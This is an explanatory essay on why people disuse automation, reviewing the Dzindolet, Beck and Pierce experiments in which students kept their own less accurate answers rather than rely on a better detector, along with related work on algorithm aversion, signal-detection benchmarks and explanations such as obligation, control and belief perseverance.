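# Disuse of superior automation: why people keep relying on their own weaker performance after learning the machine is better

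## What disuse is and how it is measured

Disuse of automation is the failure to rely on a machine when relying on it would give a better expected result than one's own judgement. In experiments that began in about 1999, college students judged whether each of some 200 photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. They then learned that a machine had made half as many errors as they had, and chose whether their rewards would depend on their own answers or on the machine's. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that most students chose their own. They did so after learning that the machine was more accurate, whereas people often neglect machines because they do not know how good the machines are.

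### Use, misuse and disuse

The term "disuse" comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In a 1997 review of that field, Parasuraman and Riley defined use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as overreliance on it, and disuse as its "neglect or underutilization". They also defined abuse, in which managers and designers automate a job without regard for how this affects human performance. Abuse occurs before the operator is involved, but it can lead to either misuse or disuse.

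*Trust in automation*, a later review by Lee and See, gives an example of each failing on the operator's side. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed, so the mills lost part of the benefit.

People can also disuse automation by silencing an alarm. On 4 January 1987, in Chase, Maryland, three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal and onto a track where an Amtrak passenger train was approaching at more than 120 miles an hour. The collision killed the passenger train's engineer and 15 passengers. The lead freight locomotive's cab had signals that repeated the ones beside the track and a whistle to alert the crew, but someone had muted the whistle. The US National Transportation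 Safety Board's accident report, *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988), lists the muting only as a contributing factor. The board found that the probable cause was the freight engineer's impairment from marijuana and the lack of automatic backup devices on all trains using the line.

Parasuraman and Riley thought that false alarms were a common cause of disuse. Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that a danger is present on one occasion in 1,000, and that an alarm catches 99 percent of real dangers but also sounds on 1 percent of safe occasions. Over 1,000 occasions it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. If designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, operators will learn to ignore it. The students, by contrast, had a count of the machine's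 errors beside a count of their own, and the machine had made fewer.

### When relying on the machine is the better choice

"Underutilization" implies that there is a right amount of use. By Dzindolet and colleagues' standard, a rational decision maker relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. An automated aid is a machine that gives a judgement on the same task as the person. What the standard requires depends on the kind of decision the person faces.

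The simplest kind is a delegation choice, in which a person chooses once whether their results will depend on their own answers or the machine's. If the person answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the machine does so with probability *q*, and each correct answer earns a reward *r*, the person can expect *rp* per question by keeping the task and *rq* by delegating it. The machine is the better choice whenever *q* is greater than *p*, whatever the reward. For example, someone who is right 80 percent of the time can expect to earn $8 by answering ten one-dollar questions themselves, or $9 by delegating them to a machine that is right 90 percent of the time.

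This rule assumes that all errors are equally serious. Suppose instead that missing a soldier is ten times as harmful as reporting one who is not there. Over 100 photographs, a machine misses ten soldiers and raises no false alarms, while a person misses two and raises 18 false alarms. The person makes twice as many errors but should keep the task, because if each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the person's errors total 38 units and the machine's total 100. The student experiments avoided this problem by paying the same for every correct answer.

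Advice taking needs a different benchmark because people see the machine's answer before giving their final answer and can combine the two. A person who is less accurate overall may still know something the machine does not. Suppose a machine is right on 80 percent of photographs and a person on 70 percent. On one photograph in five, the person sees clearly whether a soldier is there and is right 95 percent of the time; on the rest, the person is right about 64 percent of the time. If the machine does equally well on both sorts of photograph, the best policy is to overrule it on the clear ones and follow it on the others. That policy gives 0.2 × 95 percent plus 0.8 × 80 percent, or 83 percent correct, which is three percentage points better than always deferring to the machine.

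The same holds for numerical estimates, such as forecasts. Suppose that neither party is biased, that their errors are independent, and that the person's errors have variance *a* and the machine's have variance *b*. The most accurate weighted average gives the machine a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the person's typical error is 20 units and the machine's is 10, the machine should get 80 percent of the weight and the person 20 percent, and the typical error of the average falls to about 8.9. The gain depends on how independent the two sets of errors are. In this example, once the correlation between them reaches 0.5, the person's estimate has nothing useful to add and the best weight on it is zero. (Beyond that point the formula gives it a negative weight, which nobody would use in practice.)

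How good a machine is also depends on whether it works alone or with a person. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of people who monitor a system with an automated detector. The alarm threshold that was best for the detector alone was not best for the detector and the person together.

Disuse is hard to measure when people take advice. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw a slide of terrain for about three quarters of a second, then saw the machine's verdict of "present" or "absent", and then gave their own answer. The machine was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure for theirs. The researchers measured misuse by the students' error rate on slides where the machine was wrong, which was 27 percent, and disuse by their error rate on slides where it was right, which was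 13 percent. They concluded that people who see the machine's answer before giving their own lean towards misuse. They suggested that the reason was automation bias, in which the students relied on the machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because people using a machine that is right 90 percent of the time have nine chances to contradict a correct answer for every chance to follow a wrong one. At the rates just given, they would make about four times as many errors by contradicting the machine as by following it. That multiple is rough, because the published rates are averages over the groups and come from signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people separate signals from noise, rather than from plain counts. Also, the sensible person in the example above, who overrules the machine only on clear photographs,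 will sometimes contradict it when it is right, so an error of that kind is not enough to show that someone relied on the machine too little.

A delegation choice measures disuse more clearly. The person must use either all of their own answers or all of the machine's, so private knowledge about particular photographs matters only through its effect on overall accuracy, which the error counts already include. In the experiments behind the opening puzzle, students also recorded each answer before seeing the machine's, so its answers could not influence theirs. If the machine has made fewer errors and past errors are a fair guide to future performance, keeping one's own answers is the worse bet.

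### Overlooking the choice, misjudging it, or knowingly choosing worse

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that lead to bad choices about automation. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available, as when a driver has never discovered that the car can park itself. In an appraisal error, the operator knows about both options but misjudges how good one or both of them are. In an action error, the operator knowingly takes the option with the lower expected outcome. The same researchers later renamed this an intent error, which is clearer because the fault lies in what the person sets out to do.

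The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling people that an option exists deals with recognition errors. Telling them how many errors they and the machine made, known as performance feedback, ought to deal with appraisal errors. Neither should help with an intent error, because the person already has the facts right.

The students could not have made a recognition error, since the experimenter gave them the choice directly. If they also accepted that the machine was more accurate and would remain so, they did not make an appraisal error either. Only an intent error fits a person who sees both options, believes the machine is better and still chooses not to use it.

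A student can read the error counts correctly and still doubt that the machine is better. One student might attribute the gap to luck. That would usually be a poor reason. If a student made 40 errors on 200 photographs and the machine made 20, the gap is nearly three times what chance would typically produce, but few people do that calculation in their heads. Another student might reasonably expect to improve with practice on a new task while the machine stays the same. A third might suspect the experimenter of making up the numbers, since psychologists sometimes do. Each of these students has received the information and would still be making an appraisal error, if it is an error at all.

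Lee and See separate these stages using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which information shapes beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust in a machine is an attitude, and relying on it is a behaviour. The sequence can break at any point. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Such obstacles rarely arise in a delegation choice, where choosing the machine is as easy as choosing oneself. That leaves the step from information to belief and the step from belief to intention, and the choice alone does not show which one failed. To find out, a researcher has to ask people, before they choose, how many errors they expect from themselves and from the machine. Someone who expects fewer errors from the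 machine but still rejects it has made an intent error, judged by their own forecast.

Even then, whether the choice is an error depends on which outcome is counted. A student who enjoys backing their own answers, or who dislikes handing a task over, may give up a little money for something they value more. The choice is a mistake if only earnings count, but whether it is a mistake overall depends on what the student wanted. Much of the debate over explanations for disuse is about this question.

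### Statistical rules and algorithm aversion

Evidence that mechanical methods can judge better than people predates the experiments on soldiers in photographs. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the informal judgement of clinicians with simple statistical formulas on tasks such as forecasting how patients would fare. In all of the roughly 20 comparisons available at the time, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a pooled analysis of 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl pointed out that a formula always draws the same conclusion from the same facts, while a person's judgement varies with fatigue and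 recent experience. They also reported that experts who could overrule a formula in exceptional cases tended to find too many exceptions, and made its predictions worse more often than they improved them.

Resistance to such formulas is now usually called algorithm aversion, but researchers define the term differently. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who popularised it in 2015, applied it to people who avoid a superior algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Other researchers apply it to anyone who gives the same advice less weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person; giving it more weight is called algorithm appreciation. In 2020, Ekaterina Jussupow, Izak Benbasat and Armin Heinzl proposed a broader definition, a "biased assessment of an algorithm" that appears in negative attitudes as well as in behaviour.

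Disuse overlaps with all of these but is distinct from each. It depends on expected results and doesn't require a dislike of machines. A patient who prefers a doctor to an equally accurate program shows algorithm aversion in the broad sense, but this isn't disuse because the patient gives up no accuracy. A student who keeps their own answers instead of using a more accurate machine's might also have turned down a more accurate classmate. If so, the student has disused the machine without being averse to algorithms. To test whether algorithm aversion played a part, an experimenter would have to offer some students the machine and others a human partner with the same record. People can even give an algorithm's advice more weight than another person's and still give it too little weight relative to their own opinion.

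## The experiments in which students staked rewards on their own weaker scores

In 1996 Victor Riley reported that students preferred to do a task by hand even when automation was clearly the better strategy. The experiments with soldiers in photographs went further, because students saw their own error count and the machine's before choosing. These experiments came from a small group around Mary Dzindolet at Cameron University in Oklahoma, Hall Beck at Appalachian State University in North Carolina and Linda Pierce at the US Army Research Laboratory.

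Dzindolet and colleagues expected the counts to matter because, in their theory, people decide whether to use a machine by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. They drew on experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. How much automation they used depended on how capable they thought it was compared with themselves. They seldom changed their minds within a session, even though one subsystem failed from time to time.

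On this theory, people keep doing work that the machine would do better because they tend to overrate their own performance compared with the machine's. Accurate error counts should correct this mistake, and most people should then switch to the machine.

### The soldier-detection procedure

Each student viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, on a computer. About half the slides contained one soldier, whose camouflage made him easy to spot in some and hard in others. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, too briefly to search it. The student then answered whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

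The machine's answer appeared only after this. The researchers called the machine a "contrast detector" and described it as a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person.

After the last slide, the researchers told some of the students how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered a reward. In the version that Dzindolet and colleagues describe most fully, each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials would earn 50 cents in coupons for the student union cafeteria. The student had to choose whether the detector's decisions or their own would count, and then justify the choice in writing.

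Students chose after seeing all the slides, and the description implies that the ten trials were to come from those 200. If so, the error counts covered every trial the experimenter could draw. A student who thought the detector was ahead by luck, or who expected to improve with practice, would still have had no reason to keep their own answers, because the detector's lucky answers would count and later improvement would not change the student's score. The only remaining reason would be doubt about the counts themselves.

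That doubt had some basis. In one of the experiments, the detector made half as many errors as the student. A detector of fixed accuracy could not do that for every student, so the researchers presumably set its error count according to each student's. A suspicious student might have sensed something like this.

Students who received totals had also formed impressions of the detector during the slides, and these could conflict with the totals. After each slide they could see whether the detector agreed with them, but the basic procedure did not tell them who was right. A student who had plainly seen a soldier knew the detector was wrong when it answered "absent", but one who had missed a soldier could not tell whose error it was when the detector answered "present". The detector's obvious mistakes were therefore easier to notice than the student's own, and a student could reach the end of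 the slides with too low an opinion of the detector. The choices of students who never received totals are therefore weak evidence about whether people knowingly choose the worse option, and the informative groups are those that learned the detector was better.

### How many students kept their own answers

The earliest figure comes from a poster that Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck presented at a psychology conference in Savannah, Georgia, in 1999. Students in their experiment learned that the machine had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, but 67 percent still chose to ignore its decisions.

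Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported a second set of experiments in *Human Factors*. Nearly 275 Cameron University students each took part in one of three experiments. Among those who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 percent kept their own answers. This figure excludes students who received no error totals and those who learned that the detector had made about as many errors as they had. Students in the latter group lost nothing by keeping their own answers, so their choice was not disuse.

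A study that Beck led in 2000 produced a third figure, of 83 percent.

These percentages are best left separate. The studies used different samples, and some paid in coupons while others paid in extra course credit, so the gap between 67 and 83 percent could have several causes or could be chance. In each study a clear majority kept their own answers. However, all three came from the same circle of researchers using much the same procedure, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. (The group went on to use the procedure in experiments that it published in 2007 and 2009.)

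The 2002 paper also bears on whether students were rejecting machines or anyone's answers but their own. The researchers gave some students a human aid (in one experiment, the previous participant) instead of an automated one. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were generally biased towards relying on themselves, but were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though the attitudes they reported favoured the automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be close to perfect, and so react badly when a machine makes mistakes.

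Many students were unwilling to use a better human partner, so a dislike of machines alone cannot explain the result. A preference for themselves alone cannot explain it either, because it mattered whether the partner was a human or a machine. The preference for oneself looks like the broader of the two, since it appeared with both kinds of partner.

### An uncertain citation on feedback

Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 2000 conference paper by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce in which students learned of the detector's superior performance after every trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. This feedback reduced disuse.

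The number of studies supporting that finding is less clear. A 2003 NATO paper states that several forms of feedback reduced disuse without ending it, and cites "Beck et al. (2001)", but its reference list has no such entry and no matching publication has been found. The only listed work with Beck as first author is the 2002 chapter in which Beck and colleagues distinguished appraisal errors from action errors. That chapter discusses performance feedback, so the citation may have the wrong year, but this is a guess.

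The 2001 framework report cites the conference paper and also credits a finding about "multiple forms of feedback" to a work then awaiting publication. The matching entry in its reference list is the group's study of combat identification, whose abstract doesn't mention comparing kinds of feedback. These citations may all refer to the same result. All of them report that feedback helped. Only the NATO paper adds that disuse persisted, and it is a secondhand report.

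### What the students stood to lose

The rewards were small. For example, if a student made 40 errors on 200 slides and the detector made 20, the student was right 80 percent of the time and the detector 90 percent. Over ten trials at 50 cents per correct answer, the student's answers would earn $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50, so the student would give up an average of 50 cents by keeping their own answers.

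Chance could easily hide a difference of that size. If the experimenter drew ten trials independently for the student and for the detector, the student would beat the detector about 16 percent of the time and tie with it about 21 percent of the time. So a student who made the worse choice would have lost nothing by it in more than a third of cases.

When the detector makes exactly half as many errors as the student, the expected loss grows with the student's own errors. A student with 80 errors would give up $1.00, and one who guessed at random throughout would make about 100 errors and give up $1.25. Only a student who did worse than guessing could lose more.

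The experiments show that self-reliance is common when little is at stake, but they cannot show how strong the preference is, because none of them varied the size of the reward. Someone who gives up 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for the satisfaction of being paid for their own work might hand the task to the machine if $50 were at stake. Small stakes also give people little reason to think hard about the error counts, so some of the choices may have been careless rather than deliberate. Extra credit may have meant more to students than coupons did, and most students still relied on themselves in the experiments that offered it.

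Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledged this gap, but made opposite predictions about the effect of larger stakes. In general, they expected higher rewards and heavier penalties to make people try harder and so rely less on machines. They suggested that disuse might be a greater problem than misuse in combat, and mentioned interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. For their own experiments, however, they predicted that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse.

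The two predictions are compatible if the timing of the choice matters. Trying harder can improve a person's results only during the task. A student who has finished the slides can earn more only by picking the better set of answers, so a larger reward should favour the detector. A soldier decides whether to use the machine before or during the task, when trying harder might still seem a reasonable alternative. That difference makes it risky to apply the coupon results to combat, whatever effect higher stakes turn out to have.

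### When the machine answers first

The group reached a different conclusion when the machine gave its answer before the student did. This work had a military purpose. Engineers had designed two combat identification systems to keep soldiers from firing on their own side. With these systems, a gunner sends a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. The designers hoped gunners would rely on the answer only when they should.

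*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes a laboratory version with 91 college students and 226 slides of the Fort Sill terrain. Some students worked alone, and the rest saw the machine's answer before giving their own, either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students had no time limit, and the researchers told them that missing a soldier was as serious as reporting one who was not there. The error rate was 27 percent on slides where the machine was wrong and 13 percent on slides where it was right, and it was higher on the former whether the machine's accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 percent. The researchers concluded that misuse was more prevalent than disuse.

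Those two rates do not support that conclusion. Anyone who gives an informative machine some weight will make more errors when it is wrong than when it is right. Someone who made errors at the same rate in both cases would probably be ignoring it. To tell whether the students relied on the machine too much, we would have to compare the gap between their error rates with the gap for someone who used the machine as well as possible.

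*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the rule such a person would follow when both kinds of error are equally bad. Let *v* be the probability that a soldier is there, given the machine's output. The person should answer "present" if what they glimpsed is more than (1 − *v*)/*v* times as likely with a soldier in the picture as without one. Suppose that half the slides contain soldiers and that the machine is right 90 percent of the time. After it shows "present", *v* is 0.9 and the threshold is one ninth, so the person should sometimes answer "present" even when the glimpse suggests empty terrain. After it shows "absent", *v* is 0.1 and the threshold is nine, so the person needs strong evidence of a soldier to answer "present".

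The table shows the results of applying this rule to a hypothetical student who is right 80 percent of the time when working alone. The calculations assume that the student's errors are independent of the machine's and use the standard signal detection model, in which the strength of the evidence that a soldier is present follows a bell curve.

| Machine's accuracy | Student's error rate when the machine is right | Student's error rate when the machine is wrong | Student's overall error rate |
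|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| 75% | 7% | 43% | 16% |
| 90% | 2% | 68% | 8% |

In every row, this student makes the best possible use of the machine but still makes more errors when the machine is wrong. The gap widens as the machine improves, because a good user rarely contradicts an accurate machine. With the most accurate machine, the student repeats about two thirds of its mistakes, but their overall error rate falls from 20 percent to 8 percent.

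The students' actual rates of 13 and 27 percent almost match those in the first row. They would be a sign of sensible use if the machine were right 60 percent of the time, but of disuse if it were right 90 percent of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues also found that students did not rely more on the more accurate machines. Students may therefore have given the weakest machine about the right weight and the strongest one too little.

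The match is suggestive at most, because the published rates are only a rough guide to any one group, so the students may have done better or worse than 80 percent on their own. But the pattern is consistent with good use of one machine and disuse of the other, so it is not evidence of misuse.

Other experiments in which the machine answers first also tend to show disuse. People adjust their standard of evidence in the direction of the machine's verdict, as the rule requires, but by less than they should. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this pattern "sluggish". Bartlett and McCarley caution that the adjustment does not prove that people weigh evidence as the rule describes, because any tendency to agree with the machine would produce it.

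Their own experiments compared people's performance with seven models of how a person and a machine might combine their judgements. Participants, 40 of them in the first experiment, decided whether an image made of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52 percent chance of being the dominant colour. On some trials, participants had help from a machine that was right 93 percent of the time. The most efficient models combine the person's and the machine's estimates of the evidence, giving more weight to the more accurate party. In one of the least efficient, the person settles each disagreement with the machine as if by tossing a coin. The participants performed closest to the two least efficient models and well short of the ideal. It made little difference whether the machine gave only a verdict or also indicated how strong its evidence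 was.

Bartlett and McCarley also cite earlier experiments in which people with an aid did worse than they would have done by leaving every decision to whichever was more accurate, the person or the aid. When the aid is more accurate, this means always accepting its answer. People who do worse than that have lost accuracy by contradicting the aid, even though they saw its answer first.

Batka and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2003, in which people contradicted an aid that was always correct. Nobody can misuse such an aid, since following it never leads to an error, and every contradiction is a mistake. But a person who does not yet know that the aid is perfect may reasonably trust their own clear view of the evidence over its answer.

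Studies that measured how much people checked provide better evidence that automation bias is real. In a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out two flight simulation tasks by hand while monitoring a machine that handled a third. People relied on the machine too much when its accuracy stayed constant, whether at 87.5 percent or only 56.25 percent, but appropriately when its accuracy alternated between those levels every ten minutes. The overreliance also disappeared when people had no other tasks. The students looking for soldiers had a single task and unlimited time, so they had less need of a shortcut than a busy pilot does.

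Dzindolet and colleagues nevertheless attributed the contrast between their two sets of results to the order of the answers. They thought people rely on a machine that answers first, and that an underlying tendency towards disuse appears when the machine answers second. But the experiments differed in more than order. When the machine answered first, students received its advice on each slide, knew its accuracy from the start and always made the final decision. In the delegation experiments, they learned the totals at the end, if at all, and had to accept or reject the machine's answers as a whole. A student could use the machine's advice on many slides and still not want its answers to replace their own.

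An experimenter could isolate the effect of order by offering the same delegation choice to students who saw the machine's answers before giving their own and to students who saw them afterward. But the first group would have used some of the machine's information in their own answers, so relying on those answers might no longer be the worse choice.

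## Boredom, moral obligation, control and persistent belief as explanations

Students may keep their own answers because they think it wrong to collect a reward for a machine's work, even if they fully accept that the machine made fewer errors, or because they still think they are better spotters than the machine. Most of the evidence for telling these two reasons apart comes from the written justifications that students gave after choosing.

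### Boredom

Viewing two hundred slides of similar terrain could bore students, and boredom might lead to disuse in two ways. Bored students might prefer to do the task themselves because that is less dull than letting a machine do it, or they might stop caring and choose without thinking.

Boredom could explain why students chose to rely on themselves only if that choice gave them something to do. But they chose after the last slide, and the ten rewarded trials were apparently among those they had already judged. Dzindolet and colleagues also state that relying on oneself took no more effort than relying on the machine, which would be odd if students who chose themselves had ten more slides to inspect. Even if the ten trials were still to come, they would have added less than eight seconds of looking at slides.

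The researchers' own theory also predicts the opposite effect. Their 2001 framework borrows the psychologist James Shepperd's explanation of why people slack off in groups. On his account, people work hard when they think that their effort is needed, that success will bring a reward, and that the reward is worth the work. Dzindolet and colleagues put the machine in the place of the other group members. A dull task is more of a burden than an interesting one, so people should put less effort into it and rely on the machine more. They expected tiredness to have the same effect. If they were right, the long run of slides made students more willing to rely on the machine, and a livelier task would have produced even more disuse.

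They offered this as a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. In a 1982 experiment they cite, Harkins and Petty asked people to think of uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob, alone or in groups of nine. People in groups made less effort on the knife, which was easy, but not on the doorknob, which was hard. The experiment varied the task's difficulty, and a difficult task can be just as dull as an easy one.

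Carelessness does not explain the results well either. Students who chose without thinking should have split about evenly, but between 67 and 83 percent of those with a better machine kept their own answers. Careless students could produce such a majority only if they kept their own answers by default. Boredom would then explain why they didn't think, but not why they defaulted to their own answers.

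Boredom is a more plausible cause of disuse in jobs where people have to supervise the machine. An operator who finds supervising more boring than doing the task might keep manual control to stay occupied. An experimenter could test this by letting some people go home after they delegate and requiring others to stay and watch the machine. If boredom is the cause, the people who can go home should delegate more often.

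### Moral obligation

Some students wrote that they should be rewarded only for their own work. One preferred that the coupons depend on their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me". Another felt that "anything earned should be based on how well I did".

Dzindolet and colleagues found that 24 students with a human aid (43.64 percent) gave reasons of this kind, compared with nine students with an automated aid (16.67 percent). These percentages imply groups of 55 and 54 students. By the researchers' test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. They do not say which error totals these students had seen, so some of them may have had an aid that was no better than they were, in which case being fair would not have made their results worse.

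The difference between the groups makes sense if students were thinking about who deserved the reward. When the human aid was the previous participant, a student who chose the aid's answers would have collected coupons for another student's work. When the aid was a machine, nobody had earned the coupons by getting the answers right.

This pattern is evidence against obligation as a general explanation of disuse. If obligation were the main cause, students should have turned down human aids more often than machines, but in the experiments the group published in 2002, they turned down machines more often. Obligation may contribute to a general preference for one's own answers, but it can't explain why machines fared worse than human aids. Also, 45 of the 54 students with an automated aid did not mention obligation.

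People also neglect good advice when they have little reason to feel that they are taking credit for someone else's work. A person who takes advice still gives the final answer, so a correct answer feels more like their own. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and an adviser they believed was human. Disuse of both advisers was high.

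For the students who did feel an obligation, keeping their own answers was probably not an error. Suppose a student is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and that earning the reward with their own work is worth *m* dollars to the student. With ten trials at 50 cents each, the student is better off keeping their own answers whenever *m* is greater than 5(*q* − *p*). If the student is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, the threshold is 50 cents. A student need not be unusually conscientious to value an honestly earned reward at 50 cents more than an unearned one.

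Such a choice is still disuse, but more feedback would not change it, because the student has made no mistake about the machine. Larger rewards might change it. A student who merely prefers earned rewards should switch to the machine once enough is at stake, but one who thinks that taking the machine's reward is wrong might refuse however large the reward is.

One could argue that the students' sense of fairness was misplaced, since the experimenter offered both options openly and no other student lost coupons when someone chose the machine. This argument is weaker when the reward is extra credit, because if an instructor grades on a curve, a student who gains credit from a machine's answers may lower a classmate's grade.

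This kind of norm may be unusually strong when the reward is academic. Universities teach students that marks should reflect their own work and punish those who hand in other people's answers. Earning extra credit with a machine's answers looks uncomfortably similar to that, even when the experimenter allows it. If this discomfort kept students from relying on the machine, the results are weak evidence about workplaces, where using a better tool is usually part of doing the job well.

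However, the student who wrote about what was "fair" was writing about cafeteria coupons, so the feeling did not depend on course credit. It may still have depended on the setting, since an experiment on campus can feel like a test whatever the prize. To settle this, researchers would need to offer the same choice, for the same cash reward, to students on campus and to adults elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that students do not simply look for the easiest way to earn credit. Times Higher Education's *Given a choice, students pick a harder assignment* describes research by Simon Cullen and a colleague in which half the students had to complete a difficult problem set. The other half could choose an easier essay instead and could change their minds later. Very few switched to the essay. Those who kept the problem set may have felt that they ought to earn their marks the hard way, but they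 may also have wanted to learn the material or not bothered to switch.

A cleaner test of obligation would give the reward to someone else. If correct answers earned money for a children's hospital, a student could hardly think it unfair for the hospital to benefit from a machine's accuracy. Students who had kept their own answers out of fairness should then switch to the machine, while those with other reasons should not. Similarly, soldiers and doctors may take pride in their own judgement, but it makes no difference to the people who depend on them whether a correct decision came from that judgement or from a machine.

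### The need for control

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a need for control after reading why students relied on themselves when they had nothing to gain by switching to their automated aid. These students had learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, and 71 percent of them justified relying on themselves by writing that they would not earn more by relying on the aid.

The researchers asked why these students relied on themselves if the choice made no difference to the reward. They suggested that self-reliance gave students an illusion of control, and cited the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people often behave illogically to gain this illusion. A person may act as if a lottery ticket were more likely to win because they picked it themselves.

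The students' statements do not support that inference. A student with 40 errors, paired with an aid that also made 40, could expect to earn $4.00 either way. Writing that the aid would not earn them more is a correct reading of the error counts. A student under an illusion of control should expect their own answers to do better, and nothing in the 71 percent figure shows that these students did. (It doesn't show that they didn't, either, since someone who expects to do better than the aid could also write that the aid would not earn them more.)

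Indifference is a simpler explanation. A student who does not care which answers count must still choose one set, and can truthfully explain the choice by saying "it makes no difference." Indifferent students should split about evenly, though, so it matters what the 71 percent is a percentage of. If 71 percent of the whole group kept their own answers and gave this reason, something besides indifference must have influenced their choice. If the figure covers only those who kept their own answers, an equal number may have chosen the aid, and control would not be needed to explain the result.

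Even a lopsided split would not be evidence for control in particular, because inertia could also produce it. The students had spent the session recording their own answers, and the experimenter introduced the aid's answers as an alternative basis for the reward only at the end. People often want a reason to switch, and a student who sees no gain in switching has none. On this reading, "I would not earn more" fully explains why a student kept their own answers.

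Experimenters could separate these possibilities by telling students that the aid's answers will count unless they ask to use their own. Students would then keep the aid out of inertia, while those who wanted control would ask to switch. A five-cent bonus for choosing the aid would be enough to persuade indifferent students, but it should not persuade those who cared much about control.

Research on what makes people feel in control gives some support to the illusion of control as an explanation, but also raises a difficulty for it. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (2023) found that people who chose between different options reported more control than people who chose between identical ones, regardless of how many options they had or when they chose. A student who believes that both sets of answers will pay the same has nearly identical options, so by this result choosing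 should give them little sense of control.

But two sets of answers with the same number of errors would rarely have them in the same places. If the student and the aid are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will tie on ten trials only about 22 percent of the time. Otherwise, one choice will pay more, and the student can't know which. That is much like picking a lottery ticket, so an illusion of control remains possible. To detect it, researchers would have to ask students how much they expected to earn from each set of answers.

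It is also unclear what the students could have been controlling, since the slides were finished and the ten trials were drawn at random. They had the same control over the reward whether they chose themselves or the aid, because the choice was theirs either way. By choosing the aid, they gave up a connection between the reward and something they had done. Someone might value that connection without believing that it improves the odds, but then "ownership" would be a better name for the motive than "control".

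If a need for control matters, it should matter more when the rewarded trials are still to come, because the person can still affect them. An experimenter could test this by offering one group a choice about finished trials and another group the same choice about future ones. If the second group relied on themselves more, that would fit a need for control, but students might also expect to improve with practice, so the experimenter would have to measure that expectation too.

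The largest gap in the argument is that these students faced a different choice from the ones who disused a machine. Students with an equal aid lost nothing by keeping their own answers, so even a slight preference could have decided their choice. Among students whose machine was far better, 81 percent kept their own answers even though this reduced the number of coupons they could expect to earn. Neither indifference nor a correct reading of the counts can explain that. Control, ownership or inertia might, but only if the students valued them more than the coupons they expected to lose. Later experiments have measured how much people will pay to make a decision themselves, which we cannot learn from the students' written reasons.

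### Belief perseverance

Students who felt an obligation or wanted control could still believe that the machine was better. Belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited or outweighed, would mean that many students never accepted that the machine was better, however clearly the experimenter had presented the counts. Their choice would then be an appraisal error.

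*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) is the classic demonstration of persistent belief. It reports two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their actual performance. The researchers later revealed that the scores were false and had been assigned at random before the task began.

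*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that participants understood and accepted that their scores were false, yet the scores still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers watched a participant receive a false score and then overheard the researchers take it back. The observers also kept much of their first impression of that participant.

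The observers had no personal stake in the participant's ability, so vanity cannot explain why they held on to their impressions. Vanity is an even worse explanation for why people falsely told they had failed kept a low opinion of themselves. Belief perseverance applies to unflattering beliefs as well as flattering ones.

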